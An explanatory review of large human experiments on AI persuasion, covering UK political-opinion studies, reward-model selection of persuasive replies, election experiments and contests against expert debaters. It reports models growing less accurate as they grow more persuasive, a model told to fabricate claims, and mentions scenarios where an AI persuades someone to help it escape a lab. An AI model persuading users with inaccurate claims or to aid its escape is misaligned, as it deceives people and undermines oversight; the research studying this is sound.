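# Large human studies of AI persuasion and reliance, and what they can say about society

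## What large human studies of AI influence are

Large human studies of AI influence are experiments in which hundreds or thousands of people talk with an AI system, usually a chatbot, while researchers measure changes in their opinions, actions or feelings. Government institutes, universities and AI companies run them to find out how far such systems can persuade people, deceive them or make them emotionally dependent.

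Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied about 77,000 adults in the UK in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. A participant might be recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They pass a short writing test, read on a consent form that they may be talking with an AI model, and give some personal details. Software then picks a political issue at random, and the participant answers three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explains their view in a text box.

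The researchers then randomly assign whether the participant talks to an AI model, which model she talks to, and which style of argument it is told to use. If she has a conversation, the model is instructed to persuade her of a stance the researchers chose beforehand. She must complete two exchanges to be paid and can continue for up to ten. On average, people completed seven, which took nine minutes. She then answers the same three questions again, writes down why her view changed if it did, rates the conversation, and reads a debriefing.

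### Why her two ratings are not enough

If she went from 50 to 60, the model's arguments may have caused the change. But thinking about any subject for ten minutes can change a person's answer, and she may have been careless the first time. With only one participant, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

Researchers avoid this problem with a *randomised experiment*, which assigns people to conditions by chance. If the groups are large enough, they start out similar on average in every trait, including those nobody measured. Any difference between them at the end then comes from either the condition or chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

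In a hypothetical study, two thousand people rate the statement "The government should reopen closed rural railway lines." A random half talk with a model that argues for reopening, and the other half talk with the same model about cooking. The cooking group is the *control group*, the participants who have a neutral conversation or none at all, and the researchers compare everyone else with them.

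| | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded group | 50 | 61 |
| Control group | 50 | 52 |

The *persuasive effect* is the difference between the two groups' averages after the conversation, so 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points (pp) of the agreement scale. The control group's average rose by two points without any attempt to persuade them, so the effect is 9 points rather than 11.

A 9 pp effect means that people moved an average of nine points on a scale, not that 9% of them changed sides. Everyone may have moved nine points, or three people in ten may have moved thirty points while the rest stayed where they were. The size of the effect also depends on what the control group did. In the 2025 experiments, the control group had no persuasive conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted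 with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic, so the comparison also subtracts any effect of simply chatting with a machine. Effects from studies with different control groups are therefore not strictly comparable.

Randomisation also keeps the groups comparable only if people stay in the study. If participants who dislike the persuader quit before the second rating, the persuaded group is left with its more agreeable members. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and there was some sign that dropout differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore reran the analysis using each missing person's first rating as their second, which assumes the conversation had no effect on them, and the main results held.

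### Who runs the studies, and why

Much of this work comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In a talk at the end of 2025, Anna Gausen of AISI put the total at nearly 100,000 participants. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) lists about 77,000 in the political experiments, 16,000 in games where an AI system tried to get secret information out of people, and 3,500 in a month-long trial of emotionally engaging chatbots.

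AISI ran the political experiments with the Oxford Internet Institute, the London School of Economics, Stanford University and MIT, and the lead author has a post at both AISI and Oxford. AISI's parent department funded them, according to the press release by Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. Companies run similar experiments on their own products. Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the United States, the UK and India, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*.

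The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives a government's reasons for studying AI influence. As people hand more decisions to AI systems, the systems may gain the capacity to manipulate them openly or steer them without their noticing. That could erode individual autonomy and, "if applied at scale", manipulate large groups and cause social instability. The agenda names three vulnerabilities to study: to overt persuasion and deception, to one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot, and to influence too subtle for the user to perceive.

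This is mostly a worry about the future. In its December 2025 post *How do AI models persuade?*, the AI Security Institute wrote that there was "currently little evidence" of anyone using AI models to persuade people maliciously at scale. It wanted to know what makes AI persuasive before that changed, so that safeguards could target real risks. Gausen adds a motive from AI safety. Many scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system include a step where the system persuades someone to do something, such as help it copy itself out of the laboratory. If models are good at that step, those scenarios become more likely.

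The remit seems to have widened since then. An AISI job advert, reposted by Jobs Radar, describes a Human Influence team that measures the effects of advanced AI on users "to identify risks to human agency and wellbeing". The topics now include advice-giving and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as well as persuasion and deception.

### Three levels of evaluation

A chatbot that can write a convincing argument has not yet convinced anyone, and a chatbot that has convinced a thousand people in an experiment has not yet changed a country. The usual way to keep these apart comes from a group at Google DeepMind. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divided the testing of AI systems into three layers, each of which brings in more of the surroundings:

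- *Capability*: what a model can do, tested on its own.
- *Human interaction*: what happens when a person uses it.
- *Systemic impact*: what happens to the society, economy or natural environment around it.

Their running example is misinformation. A capability test can show that a model tends to produce false statements. Finding out whether anybody comes to believe them takes a test with people, because the answer depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the product labels its output as synthetic. The third layer is whether public knowledge or trust in the media suffers, which depends on factors like the health of the institutions that check facts. Weidinger and colleagues say that neither of the first two layers is sufficient for judging safety. When they surveyed the existing tests in October 2023, most belonged to the first layer. The scheme has stayed in use. *From Noise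 to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label data for AI systems, restates it unchanged.

Tests of persuasion fit the scheme fairly well. Gausen lists five ways to evaluate an AI system's influence, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Researchers can check whether a model refuses requests to manipulate someone, let it talk with a simulated user, or have experts probe it for bad behaviour. These three belong mainly to the first level. Researchers can also analyse real users' chat logs or run randomised experiments with human participants. The first two methods are the most common because a laboratory can repeat them for every new model. Gausen objects that they examine only the model's half of the conversation. An argument that looks persuasive in a transcript may still fail, depending on who reads it and what they already thought. Her team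 therefore regards randomised experiments with people as the gold standard.

The experiments are therefore on the second level, but the worry behind them is largely about the third. In its research agenda, AISI describes the problem in terms of large groups and social instability, while the methods it lists are "lab-based human user studies to measure the impacts of AI systems on individuals". Can a difference in averages between two groups of paid volunteers show how AI is affecting a society's opinions, or people's dependence on machines? The answer matters a good deal for hypotheses such as gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over society step by step as AI systems take over their work and decisions.

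Weidinger and colleagues say that the boundaries between the layers of their scheme are gradual and that a finding at one layer can foreshadow a finding at the next. They add that an effect too small to detect in individual users may become visible in the system as a whole. It seems just as possible that an effect found to be large in every experiment would not be visible in a country where hardly anyone has the kind of conversation being studied.

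*Navigating the uncharted*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a separate Societal Resilience team that monitors how people and organisations deploy advanced AI. The team maps use by sector and user group and builds indicators of risk, with emotional dependence among its first priorities. AISI apparently does not expect the experiments alone to do the third-level work.

### Model tests and population measurements

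A *model test* is a study whose result describes an AI system under conditions the researchers set. A *population measurement* estimates what is happening in a defined population, given how much and in what ways its members actually use AI.

The 9 pp from the railway example is a good model test. It measures how much this model, with these instructions, shifted these people's opinions compared with a chat about cooking. A population measurement would estimate how much AI conversations shifted British opinion on rural railways last year. The 9 pp alone is not enough for that estimate, which also depends on how many people discussed railways with a chatbot, how often they did so, what the chatbot said when nobody had told it to take a side, and what those people would have read or heard instead. Hackenburg and colleagues write at the end of their 2026 paper that to get from effects per conversation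 to a net effect on society, researchers must find out how often, and for whom, AI persuasion replaces other persuasion or reaches people who would otherwise have encountered none.

Commentators have also started to distinguish AI's ability to persuade in experiments from its influence outside them. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch, 2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, more or less states the problem in its title. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), an Oxford academic who studies AI's effects on society, likewise accepts that the systems can persuade but doubts how easily that ability turns into influence outside the experiment.

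### What a large sample buys

The benefit of a sample as large as 77,000 participants is precision. Suppose that ratings in the railway example typically lie about 25 points from the average (a standard deviation of 25). With *n* people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the persuasive effect is about 1.96 × 25 × √(2/*n*). For 100 people per group, that is 7 points either way, so if the estimate is 9, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16. With 1,000 per group the margin falls to 2.2 points, and with 10,000 to 0.7.

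Researchers need that precision because they compare so many conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models and eight styles of argument, and some of the differences they were looking for were only a point or two. Gausen similarly explains that the study's scale let the team plot persuasiveness against model size. These reasons for recruiting 77,000 people have little to do with representing Britain.

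To represent Britain, a study needs participants who resemble the British population, and a larger sample does not correct for a skewed one. Suppose half of all adults would never sign up for a paid study, and that a conversation would move them by 3 points but move the volunteers by 9. The true average for the country is then 6, but a study of volunteers will estimate 9 however large it gets, with an ever narrower margin of error. A survey site can match its participants to the census on age or sex, but the census does not record willingness to chat with an AI for money. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not opt in may respond differently from their participants, who chose to take part at about £12 an hour. Nationality can also matter. In the Google DeepMind experiment, most of the significant gaps were between Indian participants and those in the UK and the United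 States, and IBTimes UK reported that the researchers warned against applying results from one region to another.

The conversations also have to resemble those people would have outside a study. If researchers choose the topic, tell the model which side to argue and pay people to stay, the study is a model test, even with a random sample of British adults. Both teams doubt how far people would keep up such conversations unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues found that long exchanges packed with information moved opinions most, but people may be least willing to sit through those at home.

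## Experiments on changing political opinions in one conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments on political opinions between December 2024 and May 2025. Together these make up the largest study of AI persuasion they know of. The first experiment compared 13 models, from very small ones to GPT-4o. The second tested ways of training a model to persuade, and the third compared four leading commercial models from spring 2025.

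Hackenburg and colleagues count 42,357 different people in their study, based on Prolific accounts. Their abstract in *Science* gives a larger figure of 76,977 participants, and the University of Oxford's press release, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), gives "nearly 77,000 UK participants". The larger figure is the sum of the three samples (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), and many people took part more than once. If nobody entered the same experiment twice, at least four in ten people took part in more than one.

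Repeat participation makes little difference within a single experiment, because the software assigned everyone afresh each time and the groups were still comparable. It matters more for results that pool all three experiments, because two answers from one person provide less new information than answers from two people. Returning participants had also read a debriefing, so they knew that the chatbot might argue with them, and it's unclear whether that made them easier or harder to persuade. The researchers observed 42,357 people, who participated 76,977 times in total.

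### What the researchers randomised

The first conversation in the study covered ten issues from YouGov polls, on subjects such as health, immigration and tax. For all later conversations, the researchers used 697 other stances, which they wrote with help from GPT-4o and checked by hand. They kept the set politically balanced, so the models argued for both left-wing and right-wing positions.

The software randomly assigned the issue, the model, the style of argument, whether the model received information about the participant, and whether it had extra training in persuasion. A few people read a 200-word persuasive text instead of having a conversation. In the second and third experiments, the control group chatted with GPT-4o about things like dogs, office work or printed books.

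Because the software made these draws separately, one conversation could count towards several comparisons. For example, if GPT-4.5 used storytelling and had been given the participant's age and party, the conversation counted towards the results for GPT-4.5, for storytelling and for personal information. The researchers could therefore test many factors without dividing the sample into hundreds of tiny groups. The third experiment assigned about 5,400 to 5,500 people to each of three models and about 2,100 to a fourth.

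This design is particularly good for comparing models. The control group in the third experiment had only about 1,070 people, and if its average were a point too low, every persuasive effect would be overestimated by a point, but the differences between the models would stay the same. Similarly, if paid participants are unusually open to argument, they are presumably open to it whichever model they get, so the comparisons would probably still hold. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which effects among online crowd-workers correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. They conclude that the relative sizes of their effects are likely to carry over to other people even if the absolute sizes do not. Their main results also stayed much the same when they weighted the sample to match the census on age, sex and education.

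The researchers could randomly assign people to a large or a small model, but large and small models differ in more than size. They could also tell a model to use facts, but they could not add a fact while keeping everything else about its replies the same. Their conclusions about the effects of model size and information are therefore less secure than those about which model or instruction worked best.

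### Conversation against a written message

Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.94 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.60. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%. The 52% matches these figures, but 2.94 is about 48% of 6.1, so the 41% must be relative to a different baseline. Either way, reading a short message produced most of the effect of a conversation.

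An earlier American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), did not find this advantage. It compared generic messages written by a language model with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive exchanges meant to make people think harder about the issue. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic messages. Hackenburg and colleagues say their own result "contrasts sharply" with this and point out that the earlier study was smaller.

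Sample size could explain much of the disagreement. With ratings as spread out as in the railway example, a comparison of two groups of 300 people would have a margin of error of 4 points, so a real advantage of 3 points could easily go undetected. But the two studies also differed in their issues, countries and interactive conditions. The British result is the more precise estimate for an open-ended conversation of about seven exchanges, but it doesn't show that every kind of interactivity makes a message more persuasive.

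### Larger models

Developers build a language model in two main stages. They first train it on an enormous amount of text. The number of calculations this takes, called *compute*, is a common measure of a model's scale. They then train the model further to shape how it responds to people, which is called *post-training*. A company can post-train the same underlying model in different ways and release the results months apart under one name.

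Across 17 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 pp for every tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. As a formula, where *C* is compute:

gain in persuasive effect ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀(*C* of the larger model / *C* of the smaller model)

A hundredfold increase therefore adds about 3.2 pp, and a thousandfold increase about 4.8 pp. In the first experiment, the effect was 1.2 pp for the smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, which was too small to distinguish from zero. It was 5.2 pp for a small version of Meta's Llama and 8.7 pp for the largest Llama.

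The best evidence for a size effect comes from the open models, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers post-trained ten of these on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, so differences in post-training could not explain the results. Among these ten models, the gain was 1.83 percentage points per tenfold increase. Uneven dropout may have made the smallest model look more persuasive than it was, which would slightly understate the gain. Over 10% of its participants dropped out before the second rating, compared with 3% in the control group.

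Among the models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the trend was close to zero, at 0.32 pp per tenfold increase (interval from −1.18 to 1.85). In the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 pp. GPT-4.5, which is thought to be several times larger, had an effect of 10.5 pp, and xAI's Grok-3, probably larger still, had an effect of 9.1 pp. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had the smallest effect, at 8.6 pp.

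The most informative comparison is between the two versions of GPT-4o, which apparently differ only in their post-training. Across all conditions in the third experiment, the newer version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive, a larger difference than the fitted line predicts from a hundred times more compute. But OpenAI does not publish the details, so outsiders can't be sure that nothing else changed. The scale of these models is also a guess, and two tables in the paper give estimates for GPT-4o that differ by a factor of four.

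All the models in the study have since been superseded, so the ranking of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 is now mainly of historical interest. The study's trend line can't be used to predict how persuasive a newer model will be, and it was almost flat for commercial models even in 2025. If post-training matters as much as the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests, researchers will have to test each new release. The results about what makes a conversation persuasive may last longer, since they held for many models from several developers.

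### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Their more successful method used a *reward model*, a second AI system that scores the replies of the first. It works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers collect conversations for which they know how far the person's opinion moved. They had 56,283 from the first experiment.
2. They cut each conversation off at different points and train the reward model to predict, from the part so far, how persuasive the whole conversation will turn out to be.
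3. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafts several replies at each turn, here 12 or 20. The reward model scores them all, and the participant sees only the one with the highest score.

The persuading model itself learns nothing in this process. It writes as it would have written anyway, and the reward model picks.

For the open Llama models, picking replies in this way added 2.32 pp to an average effect of 7.3 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smallest Llama in this experiment went from about 6 pp to 9 pp, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The "51%" in the paper's abstract presumably refers to this increase. Commercial models gained only 0.63 pp on average, possibly because their drafts resemble one another, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

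The other method, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains the persuading model to imitate successful examples. The researchers selected about 9,300 conversations in which opinions had moved further than the participants' starting views and backgrounds would predict. Training on these added 0.26 pp, which could easily be chance. People's second ratings vary for many reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so perhaps many of the selected conversations were ordinary ones whose participants happened to change their answers. The reward model, by contrast, also learned from unsuccessful conversations.

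Hackenburg and colleagues take the result for the small Llama as a warning that people with limited computing resources could build a highly persuasive system and get around the safeguards on commercial models. Things do seem to be heading that way, but the small Llama relied at every turn on a reward model, a GPT-4o specially trained on data from tens of thousands of paid conversations. Someone with only a laptop would have had neither that model nor the data. The study doesn't show how well the method would work with a small reward model.

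### Style of argument and personal information

The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible, and each of the others prescribed a strategy from research on political persuasion. The table compares each strategy with the basic instruction across all three experiments. It also gives the *information density* for the second experiment, which is the number of fact-checkable claims the model made in a conversation.

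| Instruction to the model | Difference in persuasive effect (pp) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | +2.29 | 9.1 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 6.5 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | 6.6 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 6.1 |
| Be as persuasive as possible (basic) | 0 | 3.4 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 3.5 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.2 |
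| Ask and listen before arguing | −1.53 | 2.5 |

The models' average persuasive effect was 10.60 pp under the information instruction and 8.34 pp under the basic one, a 27% increase from changing a few lines of text. Asking and listening first, which campaigners call *deep canvassing*, did worst. Hackenburg and colleagues limit this finding to deep canvassing by an AI. The strategy may well depend on the person believing that the listener cares, and it might work much better for a human volunteer on a doorstep.

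Using personal information about participants made the model only slightly more persuasive. In some conversations, the model knew the participant's first rating and their written explanation of it. In others, the researchers used up to nine further facts about the participant, such as age, education, party and trust in AI, to train the persuading model or to help the reward model choose. On average, personalization added 0.43 pp to an effect of 8.5 pp, and no version added as much as 1 pp.

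The experiments found that giving the model a participant's profile in advance added little to its persuasiveness. This differs from what people feared after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a firm claimed to sway voters with messages matched to their personal data. But even without a profile, the model could read what participants wrote and answer their objections, so the experiments don't show how persuasive a model would be if it ignored the person altogether.

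### Are facts what persuades people?

Hackenburg and colleagues think information density explains much of the pattern. Across the eight instructions, they estimate that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a wide interval of 0.09 to 0.99. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and for 75% among the commercial models. Participants' own ratings of how much they had learned gave similar results.

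The reward model's results also fit this pattern. Using it to choose replies raised the number of claims the open models made and clearly raised their persuasiveness. For the commercial models in the third experiment, it barely changed either. The reward model had no instruction to favour facts, so it seems to have learned from the outcomes that replies with more of them tend to persuade.

Still, the researchers assigned instructions at random, and an instruction can change more than the number of claims. A model told to present evidence may also sound more confident or answer objections more directly. In the third experiment, the instruction to show that other people agree led to about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4 under the basic instruction, but was 0.9 pp *less* persuasive. The content of the claims evidently matters as well as their number. For example, "Most doctors support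 this" is a checkable claim, but it doesn't explain why the doctors are right.

Each extra claim may also persuade less when a conversation already contains many. In the first experiment, the information instruction added about 6 claims to GPT-4o's conversations and increased persuasion by 2.7 pp. In the third, which used newer models, it added over 17 claims and increased persuasion by 2.8 pp. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and participants differed, but it is a reason to be wary of extrapolating 0.30 pp per claim to a chatbot that makes a hundred claims.

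### More persuasion, less accuracy

The models made 466,769 checkable claims over the three experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers count as accurate.

The researchers compared the automatic ratings with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages and found a correlation of 0.84. All those messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was among the more accurate models. The check therefore supports the method in general, but gives less support to its ratings of GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, where accuracy fell most.

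Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

- *The information instruction.* With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 56% and 70% in the second experiment, and 72% and 82% in the third.
- *Newer post-training.* The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.
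- *The reward model.* Its choices lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points for the open models.

Supervised fine-tuning did the reverse. It raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about where it was.

If false claims persuade people better than true ones, a company that makes its chatbot more truthful will also make it less persuasive. If false claims are only a by-product of whatever makes a chatbot more persuasive, a very accurate chatbot could be just as persuasive, and fact-checking would not protect people from being persuaded by it.

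The researchers tested this in the second experiment by telling the largest Llama to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary information instruction, and persuasion was 0.7 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. They also compared conditions in which the models made the same total number of claims. More inaccurate claims did not go with significantly more persuasion in any of the experiments, and in the third, each additional inaccurate claim went with slightly less persuasion.

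Both results favour the by-product explanation. The fabrication test was rather weak, though, because the model told to make things up became only 2.5 points less accurate, so participants in the two groups heard almost the same mixture of truth and error. The test is therefore little guide to how persuasive a thoroughly dishonest chatbot would be. The AI Security Institute stresses that the findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better. It suggests that a model pushed to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and start to use weaker material. That would explain why persuasion and inaccuracy go together, but the institute presents it as only one possibility and plans to study it further.

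### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive AI would be if a campaign combined whatever worked best. They used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination of AI model, instruction, training and personal data would be, and made each prediction without using data from the conversations it was for. They then examined the actual results of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They did not simply choose the conversations after which opinions had moved furthest, because that would also have selected participants who changed their minds for unrelated reasons.

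| | All conversations | The 500 with the highest predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Effect among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 pp | 26.1 pp |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

By these averages, a participant in the most persuasive conditions heard about seven inaccurate claims in roughly ten minutes, compared with one for the typical participant.

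The 15.9 pp is an average observed with systems that existed at the time. It may understate what those systems could do, because the reward model could choose only among replies written under the same instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that it would have done better without that restriction. They also mention communication theories that posit hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, which would leave later models less room to improve. But the figure is generous in that it measures the change in paid participants' opinions right after the conversation, and part of that change had disappeared a month later.

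### Voters in three elections

Most people have stronger views about who should govern them than about issues such as taxi licensing, which makes their views on candidates harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* on the same day as the British study, reports experiments on this harder case around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants talked with an AI model that was randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates.

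Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that after the conversations, voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they had liked less. Lin and colleagues found larger effects than researchers typically find for video adverts. That is a modest benchmark. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study of 59 political advertising experiments that has "small effects" in its title.

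The two studies had similar findings about what persuades people. In the election experiments, policy arguments with facts and evidence were more persuasive than arguments about the candidates' personalities, according to Nature Asia (2025), the regional site of the journal's publisher. The claims were again not always accurate, and in all three countries, models that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than models on the other side.

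This happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Nature Asia quotes Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary on the research for *Nature*, as suggesting that the models' knowledge is uneven across subjects and that persuasion exploits the imbalance. If so, two rival campaigns could use the same chatbot with the same instructions to be truthful, and one side's voters would still hear more falsehoods. An accuracy score averaged over all topics, like the 81% in the British study, would not show this difference.

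Neither study measured an actual election. Nature Asia points out that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real politics. Knowing this might have made participants resist more than usual, or it might have made them more patient with the chatbot than they would be with a party leaflet.

The two studies are also not entirely independent. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* notes that the teams share some authors, including Hause Lin and David Rand. The studies' agreement extends the finding from policies to candidates and from one country to four, but it is weaker evidence than a replication by unconnected researchers.

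## Experiments comparing AI with skilled people and measuring real actions

The 2025 experiments in Britain compared chatbots with each other, with short written messages and with neutral conversations, but never with a human persuader. This makes it hard to judge how impressive the results are, because a good campaigner might also have moved people 9 points on a policy question in ten minutes.

Earlier comparisons with people had been inconclusive. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a blog essay, describes a 2025 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of seven experiments. On average, the AI systems were about as persuasive as people, but the results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The people the AI was compared with were often crowd workers with no particular skill in persuasion.

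Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, recruited much stronger opponents and paid them to win. They have since revised this preprint (a paper released before peer review) and retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. It covers four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

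### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The first three experiments worked much like those of 2025, with ten British policy statements, for example that the UK should keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. This time, though, the website matched each participant with either an AI model or a person who was logged in and waiting, and participants weren't told which. The two took turns writing messages, typically for seven turns and 14 minutes.

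The AI side consisted of commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with the instruction that had worked best in 2025, to present facts and evidence. On the human side were four groups:

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
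| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Each lead has a 95% interval of about 1.5 points either way and describes opinions straight after the conversation.

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers after four elimination rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Every group could win prizes, up to £1,000 for the best canvasser, debater or tournament winner. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI.

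The researchers even let the debaters vote on which issues to argue. This probably gave them less of an advantage over the AI than it seems to, because the AI argued the same issues and also benefited from any that were easy to defend.

Averages could hide a few people who were better than the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments. None of the estimates was higher than the AI's. The best person, a debater, reached 9.9 pp, four points below the AI. But each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's skill precisely, so the statistical model pulls every estimate towards the average of that person's group. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates (some debaters had two) were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would have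 produced about 16. It's therefore unlikely that many of these people could beat the AI, but one exceptionally persuasive person would be hard to detect.

The AI led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 percentage points. Its lead was larger among people who disagreed with the statement at first, perhaps because someone who already rates it at 85 out of 100 can rise by only 15 points. In the first two experiments, people were less likely to drop out of the AI and control groups than the other groups. The AI still led when the researchers made the least favourable assumption about who had left.

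### Coaching the debaters

If the AI simply argues better, people may be able to learn from it. Board-game players have improved after exposure to programs that beat the best humans. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their own transcripts, seeing how much each conversation had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

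The debaters then argued the same issues again. Their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable claims. They went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, while the AI made about 37. The debaters' persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

Still, the coached debaters' effect of 9.7 pp was the largest of any human group. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 pp, down from 6.0 pp before coaching. The table shows 4.6 pp instead of 6.0 pp because it uses the AI's average over three experiments, while the 6.0 pp uses only the first, in which the debaters took part. Debaters would still have to type their messages even if they knew exactly what the AI would write.

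### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The second experiment therefore included an AI constrained to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

It's easy to delay a reply, but language models are bad at keeping to a word count. The researchers got round this by giving each model a new target every day:

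target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations completed. Suppose the debaters average 50 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations. Its target for the second half is (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40 words. Individual messages can still be too long or too short, but the model's average matches the debaters' by the end.

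With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI was 4.2 pp more persuasive than the constrained one, about the same as its lead over the debaters.

This is better evidence for the importance of information than the 2025 study, in which a model told to use facts might also have argued in a different style. In this experiment, both versions were told to use facts, and the researchers changed how much the AI could write and how fast. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by only about half as much, and they found the constrained AI more human.

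Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion between conditions. This figure comes from comparing a fairly small number of group averages, so it is less decisive than it looks.

The number of claims doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters fewer than five, yet they tied, so the debaters were apparently more persuasive per claim. The researchers' analysis weakly supports this. With the constrained AI included, people did 1.4 pp better than AI at an equal number of claims, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) includes zero. The test also can't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers restricted both at once.

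More information is not always more accurate. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so.

### Would the lead survive in speech?

If the AI won because it could write so much so quickly, its lead should shrink in spoken conversation. Most people read much faster than they type, so a text chat favors anyone who can produce text instantly. Speech removes much of that advantage. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the AI's average reply would take two minutes, and the AI couldn't go much faster without losing the listener. A debater could have spoken about 240 words in the 95 seconds she needed to type 54. Competitive debaters train to speak, so having to type may have handicapped them more than it would most people.

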